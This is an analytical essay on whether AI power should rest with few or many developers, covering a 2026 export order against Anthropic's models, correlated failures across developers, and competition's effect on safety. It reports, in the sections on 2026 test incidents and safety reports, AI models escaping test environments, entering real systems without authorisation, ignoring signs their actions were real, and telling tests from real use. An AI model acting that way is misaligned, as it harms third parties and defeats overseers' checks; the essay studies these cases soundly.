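The US government can switch off an AI company's models without owning the company. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary. Bloomberg obtained a copy of the letter, which required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", wherever located (*Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, republished in News Times, 2026). Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties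 but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected that the government was recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people because of a "narrow potential jailbreak". A jailbreak is a way of getting round a model's safeguards.

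*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the very different accounts that Sacks and Anthropic gave of the danger. According to Sacks, a trusted partner had shown that users could turn Fable into something like a cyber weapon, and Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique revealed only minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later confirmed that the partner was Amazon. Anthropic found that the other models it tested, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code that showed how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

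These tests support Anthropic's account of this particular jailbreak, but Anthropic ran them and had a lot of money at stake. The government has not published its own assessment. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee in July that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks. He also said that other departments had not reviewed it because the law did not require them to.

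On 26 June the government allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. The company promised the government early access to future models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security.

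The case shows how quickly someone who can compel the developer of a closed model can cut off all its users with one instruction. Such a letter would not have cut off anyone running an open-weight model on their own computers.

Having several developers helped only in part, because American developers compete with each other but are all subject to the same government. Customers could switch to Anthropic's older models or to a competitor's. But Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government also asked OpenAI to restrict its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, and OpenAI did so. Kessler said companies now knew that his agency had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

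However, the case is weak evidence for the coup scenarios. No one used the models to gain power over the public, and the shutdown lasted 18 days. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that Europeans should not read the shutdown as a deliberate "kill switch" against allied countries, since the government may have had a legitimate security concern. The power to shut down a model can also be desirable. If Fable had really let amateurs attack power grids, the ability to withdraw it within hours would have been very valuable. A bill by Ted Lieu and another member of Congress would require frontier developers to be able to suspend or shut down their models in an emergency, according to Lieu's office.

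### The vulnerable world hypothesis

People who favour concentration can also argue that it protects freedom. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been harmless or beneficial on balance, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. In his best-known example, anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home from common materials. Such bombs are in fact difficult to build, but nobody knew that until scientists investigated the physics.

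Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps progressing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, the world has no effective way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. He defines devastation as at least 15% of the world's population dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade.

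Even a few dangerous people matter a great deal in such a world. If one person in a million would use a weapon of this kind, a population of eight billion would contain 8,000 such people. A police force that stopped 99.9% of them would still miss eight. Preventing every attack would therefore require nearly total surveillance. Bostrom describes one version in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones while AI software scans for suspicious behaviour.

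Applied to AI, the argument is that releasing a powerful model to protect people's liberty could leave them with much less of it. If a model could help its user cause mass death and only a few companies had it, a government could protect the public by watching those companies. Once millions of people had copies, the government would have to watch all of them, and frightened voters might well demand that surveillance.

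Bostrom does not claim the hypothesis is true, and he recognises that the surveillance it might call for could sustain a tyranny. The argument also depends on defence failing. If vaccines, secure software and controls on dangerous materials kept pace with attackers, wide access would not require monitoring everyone. Concentration may not contain a catastrophic technology either, because spies can steal weights and other developers can rediscover the same methods. Yet the argument is hard to answer when a capability is catastrophic and has no good defence. Even someone who greatly fears abuse of power should then prefer a few accountable owners to universal access.

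Supporters of distribution can reply that AI would also make surveillance much cheaper for whoever controlled it. A secret police force used to need many informers and clerks, whose work AI could replace. The government that enforced the safeguards might itself become the concentrated power that Davidson and colleagues warn about.

### What releasing weights does and does not spread

Bostrom had already raised a separate concern, that openness can make AI races closer, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He considers openness about source code, scientific results, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He expects it to be mostly beneficial in the short term, because more people can use the technology. Sharing safety techniques and goals also looks good in the long term. Sharing code and science is more troublesome because it helps developers who are behind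 catch up. Developers may then be nearly level as they approach very powerful AI, and one that pauses to add a safety measure is more likely to lose the race.

In the race equations, openness shrinks the lead that lets a developer be cautious. Gan's opposite result depends on companies publishing every capability finding immediately. Actual releases of model weights look more like the case Bostrom analyzes, in which developers share much of their knowledge but can still win by skipping a precaution.

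How far releasing a model's weights spreads power depends on who has the chips to run it. Suppose a leading company has enough chips to run a million copies at once and a university has enough for a hundred. After the release, both have the same model, but the company still has 10,000 times as much AI labour. In the coup scenarios, much of the danger comes from running enough copies to replace a whole workforce or do years of research in weeks, which the public could not match just by having the weights.

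Even one copy of a released model can make its user more independent. An activist can get advice from it on a private computer without a company or government reading the conversation, and a hospital can keep using it after the developer withdraws it. But one copy is also enough for some forms of misuse, so a release may spread the ability to do harm more evenly than the ability to hold a powerful developer in check.

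A developer with hundreds of millions of users also earns money for its next chips and learns from how people use its products. An open-weight competitor can reduce that income by forcing prices down, which is probably the main way that releasing weights weakens a dominant company. But some of the business may move to the large cloud companies that rent out computers to run open models. Users also still depend on the original developer to release new versions, although they can keep the old weights indefinitely.

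### Checks on a few owners

An alternative to spreading ownership is to leave the strongest AI systems with a few owners and give other people the power to inspect the systems, block the owners' decisions or share control. If these checks work, they could limit abuse without putting dangerous models in everyone's hands.

Courts were slow to help in the June case. On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, with a serious argument that the government had exceeded its powers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that export rules restrict the "release" of technology to foreigners, whereas someone who sends questions to Fable never sees its weights or code. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the government's own published opinions had long treated remote use of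 cloud software as outside export control. But the government lifted the order a week after the customer sued, while the case was still pending. Courts are much less able to correct an abuse that achieves its purpose in days than one that lasts for years.

Audits can come earlier. Two days before the order, Amodei called for mandatory testing of frontier models by qualified third parties, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Davidson and colleagues would add audits for hidden loyalties, which need deeper access than an ordinary customer has. Tests also need agreed consequences. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that the United States has no standard process for judging a model's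 risks and no proportionate remedies, so officials fall back on emergency controls and private pressure.

Shared control goes further than outside scrutiny because it also lets outsiders act. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers share their strongest systems with several independent parties, and that governments buy AI for critical functions from more than one supplier. A reader of Forethought's note proposed that one central project do the expensive initial training and the safety tests, while more than five companies adapt the model and sell it. Under that plan, only one organisation could train a dangerous model, but it would not control how everyone used the model.

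Forethought considers similar arrangements and doubts that they are as robust as competition. A company that falls behind its rivals loses customers whatever its leaders want, but a government can rewrite the rules that bind its own project. Forethought also asks what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its checks and balances. Every legal check has this weakness to some degree. A judge's order has force because officials and police will carry it out, and AI might replace them.

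Having several independent developers protects customers from being cut off more reliably than it protects the public from a government that wants to misuse AI. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon because it was an independent company, but the Pentagon could look for another supplier. When several companies sell similar models, they can block a government only if all of them refuse. A sole supplier could block it alone, but would probably be so closely tied to the government that it would be less likely to try. Protecting the public requires laws that bind the government whichever supplier it chooses, and enough people in its service who can still refuse an illegal order.

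## Whether many developers fail separately or together

Whether extra developers make a harm more or less likely depends on how many of them have to fail before it happens.

### One failure or all of them

One developer's failure is enough to cause some harms. If one developer lost control of a superintelligent system, the customers of careful developers would suffer along with everybody else, which is why Rendall and colleagues warn of a race "that all humanity could lose". Other harms occur only if every developer fails. For example, a hospital that can switch between five AI suppliers loses its service only if all five go down at once.

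Suppose each of n developers fails with probability p, and no failure makes another more likely. Then

chance that at least one fails = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

chance that all fail = pⁿ

With five developers and p = 10%, the chance that at least one fails is 41%, and the chance that all fail is 0.001%. With a single developer, both chances are 10%.

Now suppose that half of each developer's risk comes from a cause they share, such as a flaw in a training method that all five use. The shared cause strikes with probability c = 5%, and then everyone fails. If it doesn't strike, each developer still fails for reasons of its own with probability q, which has to be about 5.3% to keep each developer's total risk at 10%. The formulas become

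chance that at least one fails = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − q)ⁿ

chance that all fail = c + (1 − c)qⁿ

| Developers | At least one fails, independent | At least one fails, half shared | All fail, independent | All fail, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 14.7% | 1% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 41% | 27.5% | 0.001% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 65% | 44.7% | 0.00000001% | 5.0% |

The shared cause leaves the average number of failures among five developers at one half, but it makes them more likely to fail together, so more occasions pass with no failure. That helps when one failure is enough to do the damage. It is much worse for the hospital, because the chance of losing all five suppliers rises 5,000-fold, and adding more suppliers cannot bring it below 5%.

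Some harms require several developers to fail, but not all. If three of five must fail, the risk is 0.9% when failures are independent and 5.1% when half of each developer's risk comes from a shared cause. If each failure does separate damage, as when criminals use each developer's model for fraud, the expected damage is the same with or without a shared cause.

Having more developers build a catastrophically dangerous system creates more chances for one of them to make a mistake. Extra checkers of a single system do improve safety, as long as they don't all miss the same things, because a flaw gets through only if every checker misses it. The table also keeps each developer's risk at 10% regardless of how many there are, although competition could raise that risk for all of them together.

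### The unilateralist's curse

The same arithmetic applies to decisions that any one actor can take alone. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) consider a group of agents who care only about the common good, each of whom could launch an initiative that affects all the others. They show that if each agent follows its own judgement, somebody will launch the initiative more often than is best.

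Suppose five developers have equally capable models, and publishing the weights of any one of them would have a value of −1, where negative values mean harm. No developer knows this value, so each estimates it independently, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and publishes if its estimate is above zero. One developer alone would publish by mistake 16% of the time. With five, the chance that at least one publishes is 58%, and with ten it is 82%. This happens even though no developer is selfish or careless, because the most optimistic one determines whether any weights are published, and the most optimistic estimate in a group tends to be too high.

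Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this with the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else valued the item at less. A bidder who understands the problem bids below their own estimate, and developers could similarly demand stronger evidence before they publish. In the example, if each of the five publishes only when its estimate exceeds about 0.8, the chance of a harmful release falls back to 16%. Five cautious developers with independent estimates would then decide better than one, because they would miss fewer beneficial releases. If publication would do good worth +1, at least one of the five would publish 98% of the time, compared with 84% for a single developer that publishes whenever its estimate exceeds zero.

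This supports the reply in *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* that whether a group suffers from the curse depends on how its members reason. To avoid the curse, each developer must know roughly how many others could act, and must hold back even when its own analysis favours going ahead. A developer that profits from publishing has a reason not to hold back. If all five developers rely on the same faulty risk assessment, the chance of a harmful release is again 16%, but the extra developers also add no information.

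Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", which would restrain agents from acting alone against the judgement of the rest. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support this principle. The objection is fair against the principle as a general rule, since people who ignored the consensus have done a lot of good. The objection is weaker for releases of dangerous models, because a mistaken release cannot be recalled.

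### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers have tested whether people who work separately fail independently. In N-version programming, several programmers write versions of the same program without consulting each other, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, combining three mediocre programs can produce an excellent system.

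In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 test cases before it was accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million randomly generated cases and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

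Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was wrong less than 1% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when about 127 would be expected if they failed independently. Three or more failed together on 704 cases, when fewer than one would be expected, and eight failed together on two cases.

Copying does not seem to explain the shared faults, because those that Knight and Leveson had analysed all turned up at both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but goes wrong when the computer rounds numbers. More than one programmer overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. About half of all faults appeared in more than one program, and the programmer with the most experience of this kind of software shared several faults with others.

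Some supporters of N-version programming, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, and his former students, criticized the paper. They objected that the student programmers had written the versions casually, without a proper development process or adequate testing, and said that better methods had given different results. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were more reliable than those in the critics' own experiments for which failure rates were available, and that they could find no evidence that the critics had tested for independence. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics then collected the same kind of data from 20 other programs and also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently.

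Knight and Leveson clearly had the stronger case on the narrow question, but their result still leaves N-version programming with considerable value. In their experiment, a single program failed on average 700 times in a million and a vote among three failed 40 times in a million, a 17-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed about once in a million. The programs were short, at most about a thousand lines, and Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to other software.

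Their reply adds a finding that matters more for AI, that programs can fail together even when their faults look unrelated. This happens because some inputs are harder than others, and different people make different mistakes on them. Further testing may not help, since whoever designs the tests is likely to overlook the same difficult cases. An experiment by Shimeall and Leveson found that even extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that caused programs to fail together.

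Nobody can check by experiment whether very rare disasters are independent. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* makes this argument about software on which lives depend. If two systems each fail once in 10,000 uses, independence predicts a joint failure once in 100 million, and a tester would need several hundred million trials to check this. Anyone who multiplies small probabilities to show that five AI developers will not all fail is assuming independence, which the evidence cannot confirm.

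### Errors that language models share

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made programs so cheap to write that people are again experimenting with many versions of the same one. But if different language models also make the same mistakes, the versions they write will be less independent than they look.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer an average of 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on the other. Random choice would have given 33% and 13%, respectively.

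Models from the same company agreed more, but only by 2 to 7 percentage points after accounting for other features. A shared architecture (the basic design of the network) added about 8 points. The errors of more accurate models were also more alike, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs. A customer who buys from two leading developers for safety may therefore get less protection than one who pairs two weaker models, although the leading models will make fewer mistakes.

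However, random choice is a weak baseline. A good exam question includes a tempting wrong answer, and two people who have never met will often both choose it. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly will be counted as sharing an error, and this will affect accurate models most. Some of the measured agreement must therefore come from the questions rather than from anything the models have in common.

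Counting how many models miss the same question gives a measure closer to the one required to calculate the chance that all of them fail. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models in its sample got wrong. If each model had missed a random half of the questions, the chance of all 37 missing any particular one would have been less than one in 100 billion. Some questions are harder than others, as some radar cases were, and adding a 37th model did not help with these 160.

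Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been independent. Some of those applicants were no doubt unsuitable, and employers with the same vacancy ought to agree about them. Even so, if one model underrates an applicant, that applicant has much less chance of finding another that doesn't.

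The result on using models to check other models is more worrying for safety. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was especially strong for models from the grader's own company. Developers who use AI to check AI should therefore expect the checker to miss some of the errors they most need it to find.

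*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests that the problem extends to judgements about the future. It reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell together exactly. These figures are less alarming than they look, because the study measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Three forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception. A comparison with independent human forecasters would show how much of the correlation is peculiar to AI.

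Models from different developers could make the same mistakes for several reasons. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* proposes that developers all train on large parts of the public internet, reward models in similar ways for answers that people like, and use the same kind of network, the transformer. Distillation is another likely cause, since it can pass on a model's mistakes along with its skills. Developers also depend on the same few chip makers, so a hardware fault or supply interruption could affect many of them at once, though it would be more likely to cause outages than to make models give the same wrong answers.

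Outsiders can't always see these links. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between a Google model and one from the company Writer, yet found that the two chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. Counting the companies that sell models may overstate how many independent models there are.

### The test incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, four rival developers found that their models had entered real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. It reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. OpenAI (2026) disclosed a similar incident on 4 August, and Meta disclosed one the next day. Google confirmed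 three incidents in September, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026).

These incidents involved separately trained models from four companies, but all took place in tests built or run by one outside firm, Irregular. The test environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet, but a configuration error had left it connected. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quoted an Irregular spokesperson as saying that Meta's case involved the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's, and the firm later confirmed to Sabin that Google's did too. The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026), which appeared before Google's disclosure, called this a single point of failure in frontier model testing.

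The breach at Hugging Face was a separate case, in which OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment themselves.

Irregular's error let the models reach the internet, but it does not fully explain what they did there. Anthropic at first considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which had been told that they were in a simulation. In September, after finding a fourth incident, Anthropic revised that view and concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their task recklessly. Google's models stopped when they recognised that the companies were real, while an older Claude model recognised the same thing and carried on.

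A separate test suggests that models from different firms share some tendencies. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave models internet access deliberately, not through a configuration error, and still recorded 19 events in which models from OpenAI and another developer went beyond what it had authorised. The institute thinks unclear instructions may have contributed, and both developers' models received the same instructions, so the episode doesn't show whether the shared fault was in the models or in the test. None of the incidents gives a failure rate for the industry, because the disclosures cover the tests that went wrong and don't show how often other contractors' tests went right.

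One advantage of a common cause is that people can find and repair it for everyone at once, whereas four unrelated faults would each have needed a separate discovery and repair. Anthropic began its search only because OpenAI had published its own failure, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. Irregular notified the developers concerned in late July. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular then cut off internet access for all the models it tests.

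If five contractors tested every developer's models, one contractor's mistake would no longer expose the whole industry in the same way. But there would be five test environments to secure, and a model can do damage if any one of them is open to the internet. The benefit would be better detection, because a dangerous tendency would go unnoticed only if all five contractors missed it. Each contractor would need to design its own tests for this to work, since five contractors running the same tests would probably have the same blind spots.

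## Evidence on how competition changes care

### A race between paid volunteers

The race models assume that people will give up safety for speed when a rival might win. In July 2026, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reported an experiment in which volunteers played such a race for money. They played in pairs, each in the role of a company. In every round, both players simultaneously chose to develop a technology safely or unsafely. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. The unsafe choice also earned more money in that round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so players could not plan an unsafe move for the last round.

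The player who had gone further won 100 tokens, worth £2, and tied players shared them. Winners and tied players then faced a possible setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race:

chance of a setback = maximum risk × share of rounds played unsafely

The maximum risk was 10% for some pairs, 60% for others and 90% for the rest. In a race of nine rounds, which is the expected length, two players who always choose safety earn 59 tokens each. Two players who never choose it can expect 61 tokens each if the maximum risk is 10%, 27 if it is 60% and 7 if it is 90%. But even at 90%, a player who makes a single unsafe move against a rival who makes none can expect 99 tokens, so each player is strongly tempted to make an occasional unsafe move.

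The researchers analysed data from 338 players recruited online. From the second round onwards, players chose the unsafe option 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. The researchers had preregistered two main predictions, and neither held. They expected players to be safer at 90% than at 60%, and they expected people who liked gambling to play less safely. They measured how much players liked gambling by asking each one to pick one of six coin-flip bets.

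The 10% group is hard to compare with the others. The researchers added it after seeing the first results, and South Africans made up 69% of it but only 23% of the 60% group. Once the researchers accounted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

The study's main findings come from exploratory analyses that the researchers chose after their predictions failed. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their rival had just done so. Depending on the statistical model, the odds rose by a factor of 1.8 to 2.4. For a player who otherwise chose the unsafe option half the time, that would mean choosing it roughly 65% to 70% of the time. In the model the researchers had registered in advance, the factor was only about 1.3 and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

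The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just played safely, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter in one of the two fullest models, but the effect was smaller and not statistically significant in the other. Players usually fall behind because they play safely while their rival does not, and the estimates imply that the size of the gap made almost no further difference in that situation. Among players who had just made an unsafe move, those further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to make another. These results are hard to interpret partly because people who often play unsafely tend to be ahead as a result.

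The better-supported result is that people respond to what their rival does, though even this needs a new experiment to confirm it. A rival's move, whether safe or risky, made the same kind of move more likely in reply. But the players could see each other's choices and accumulated risk after every round, and AI developers rarely know that much about each other.

The experiment cannot show the effect of adding competitors, because every player had exactly one rival. Nobody played without a rival, so some of the unsafe choices may reflect the higher pay rather than competition. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt people who had no part in the decision.

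### Biologists who fear a rival

In real workplaces, researchers can sometimes measure both how many rivals people face and how well they do their work. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. These biologists deposit their results in a public database, which scores each structure on objective measures such as how much detail the experiment captured. Whoever publishes a structure first gets most of the credit, so a biologist who spends another month improving the work risks someone else publishing first.

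Hill and Stein used what scientists knew about each protein beforehand to predict how often other papers would cite its structure. They compared very promising proteins (the 90th percentile) with unpromising ones (the 10th). Teams were 60% more likely to race each other to solve the structures of the promising proteins. Scientists finished these structures over two months sooner, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

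Promising proteins might also be harder to solve, which would lower quality even without competition. To test this, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups that try to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals and have less reason to hurry. The quality of their structures also fell as proteins became more promising, but less steeply than it did for other scientists. If competition explains only the difference between the two trends, it led scientists to finish promising proteins about four months sooner and lowered the quality of those structures by 0.4 standard deviations.

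One of Hill and Stein's results fits less well with the others. When they compared structures that had been the subject of a race with those that had not, the raced structures took less time but were not measurably worse. Hill and Stein reply that scientists react to the rivals they fear, and that the database shows only the rivals who turned up. They therefore used an indirect test based on human proteins, which attract more competition because they matter for medicine. The quality of human protein structures was 0.2 standard deviations lower, but these proteins were only 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race. Taken literally, this would mean that going from no chance of a race to a certain one lowers quality by seven standard deviations, which is implausible. Human proteins probably differ in some other way too, or the record of races misses most of the competition that scientists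 feel.

A survey experiment avoids this problem. Hill and Stein asked 309 of these biologists to imagine a project and randomly told them that a rival team was either very unlikely or very likely. Those told that a rival was very unlikely said they would take 17 months to finish, while those told that one was very likely said 11. The second group also planned slightly fewer precautions, such as repeating the key experiments, and scored 3.4% lower on an index of six. A survey of over 8,000 researchers in several sciences gave similar results in most fields. People may not act the way they answer, but scientists who wanted to look careful would understate how many precautions they would skip.

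Projects with a rival therefore seem to take a third less time but lose a much smaller share of the checks that scientists consider essential. Similarly, an AI company that shortens its testing period has not necessarily dropped a proportionate number of tests.

Other scientists later recovered about three quarters of the quality lost to racing, usually by redoing the work from scratch. Hill and Stein estimate that these improvements have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. A low-quality protein structure does little damage before someone improves it, but with a dangerous AI system there might not be time for a second attempt.

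### Lenient garages and better hospitals

New York State requires regular emissions tests for cars, which private garages carry out at a price the state sets. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million of these tests at more than 11,000 garages. Each extra competitor within about two city blocks raised a garage's pass rate by 0.07 percentage points. Only 7% of cars fail, so this amounts to passing about one in every 100 cars that should have failed.

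The garages had a financial motive to be lenient. A driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to come back the next year, and a regular customer could be worth thousands of dollars in repairs. Some stations tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police department or a university, so they had no customers to lose. These stations did not become more lenient when there were more stations nearby. That makes it less likely that garages in crowded areas pass more cars simply because the cars are cleaner or because garages learn tricks from each other.

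Bennett and colleagues also found that each additional competitor had a smaller effect than the one before, though the effect continued up to about the sixth. If AI development worked the same way, going from one developer to three would matter more than going from five to seven. New garages, which had few loyal customers and could not attract customers by charging less, were especially lenient when they had many competitors.

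English hospitals show the opposite effect. In 2006, the National Health Service gave patients a choice of hospital for planned treatment. The government fixed the price of each treatment and published information about quality, so hospitals could attract patients only by offering something better. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues, 2011) compared areas with many hospitals within patients' reach to areas with few. After the reform, deaths within 30 days of a heart attack fell faster where there was more competition. For each additional standard deviation of competition, the death rate fell by an extra 0.31 percentage points a year. The average death rate was about 14%.

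In *Death by Market Power*, Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper reached a similar conclusion from data on 162 hospitals, and found that hospitals facing more competition did not spend more. Heart-attack survival was 2.3 percentage points higher at the hospitals with the most competition than at those with the least, according to the American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016).

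Someone having a heart attack does not compare hospitals, so patient choice cannot have improved heart attack care directly. Cooper and colleagues suggest that competing for planned operations led hospitals to improve their management, which also helped emergency patients. If they are right, competition over the qualities customers notice can sometimes improve other qualities too.

Later work makes the benefit less certain. Moscelli, Gravelle and colleagues (2018), in *Heterogeneous effects of patient choice and hospital competition on mortality*, followed patients for longer and distinguished between types of heart attack and stroke, whose death rates differ greatly. They found that the reform reduced deaths after hip fractures by about 0.6 percentage points, against an average death rate of 3.5%, but had no significant overall effect on deaths from heart attacks or strokes. Other studies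 they review found slightly worse results for planned hip and knee replacements where hospitals had more competition. The English evidence therefore supports the claim that competition can improve care, but probably not that it reliably does.

### What buyers can see and what they want

Competition had opposite effects in English hospitals after 2006 and in New York's garages. Prices were fixed in both cases, so fixed prices cannot explain the difference. A better explanation is that patients want to survive their operations, while drivers want their cars to pass the emissions test, and the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in which garage a driver uses.

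Customers must also be able to recognise good care. During the 1990s, English hospitals competed mainly on price, and buyers had little information about quality. Propper, Burgess and Gossage found in *Competition and quality* that competition in that period increased heart-attack deaths but shortened waiting times. Everybody could see waiting times, so hospitals seem to have shortened them while letting aspects of care that nobody measured get worse. The later reform changed prices and information together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Family doctors probably helped too, because a doctor who sends many patients to the same hospital learns how they fare, while most patients have a given operation only once.

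In the protein database, by contrast, anyone can look up the quality of a structure, yet scientists still rush because journals and colleagues give most of the credit to whoever is first. Making quality visible therefore helps only if the people who give the rewards care enough about it.

Competition appears to improve workplace safety. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* describes a study in which companies under competitive pressure spent more on safety and had lower injury rates. Injuries are easy to count, and employers lose money and workers when they happen. But companies under competitive pressure may differ from others in many other ways, and the result covers only harm to a company's own staff.

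AI has customers of both kinds. A bank that buys a model for customer service will notice if the model invents account balances, and can switch to a more reliable competitor, so more developers should mean more reliable models. But the bank is in the driver's position when it comes to misuse by others. It has little reason to pay extra for a model that is less likely to help a stranger make a biological weapon. It may even prefer the less careful model, because safeguards sometimes block harmless requests.

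The bank couldn't easily check for such dangers either, since even developers find them hard to test for. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. The field studies therefore suggest that competition will improve the reliability that customers experience but do much less to protect against rare or distant harms, and may well weaken that protection.

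### Promises that depend on rivals

AI developers have said that how careful they are depends partly on their rivals. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it will handle dangerous capabilities, and reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to make such a change only after confirming that the risks had changed, announcing the adjustment and judging that it would not meaningfully increase the overall danger.

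Such a clause has a sensible rationale, since a company that withholds a dangerous capability that a rival already offers everyone loses customers and protects few people. But the clause also lets the least careful developer lower the standard for the others, and having more developers makes it more likely that one of them will. If each of four rivals independently had a 10% chance of releasing a system with such a capability, OpenAI would have a 34% chance of being able to invoke the clause.

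Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic had promised in its original Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. In February 2026 it went further than Google DeepMind and dropped, in the third version of the policy, its promise to stop even if other developers did not. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense to make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic now separates the steps it will take by itself from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and has promised regular public reports on its models' risks.

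According to *Time*, Anthropic would still consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This condition closely resembles the race equations, in which a developer can be only as cautious as its lead allows. A company level with its rivals would not have to consider a delay, even if it thought the danger was just as great.

These revisions are the most direct evidence that competition weakens developers' commitments, because the companies themselves give competition as the reason. But a company could also blame its rivals to excuse dropping a promise it found burdensome. A weaker promise also doesn't prove that the company has become less careful in practice. Anthropic may have decided that it would never have kept the old promise, in which case the main change is that its policy is now more honest.

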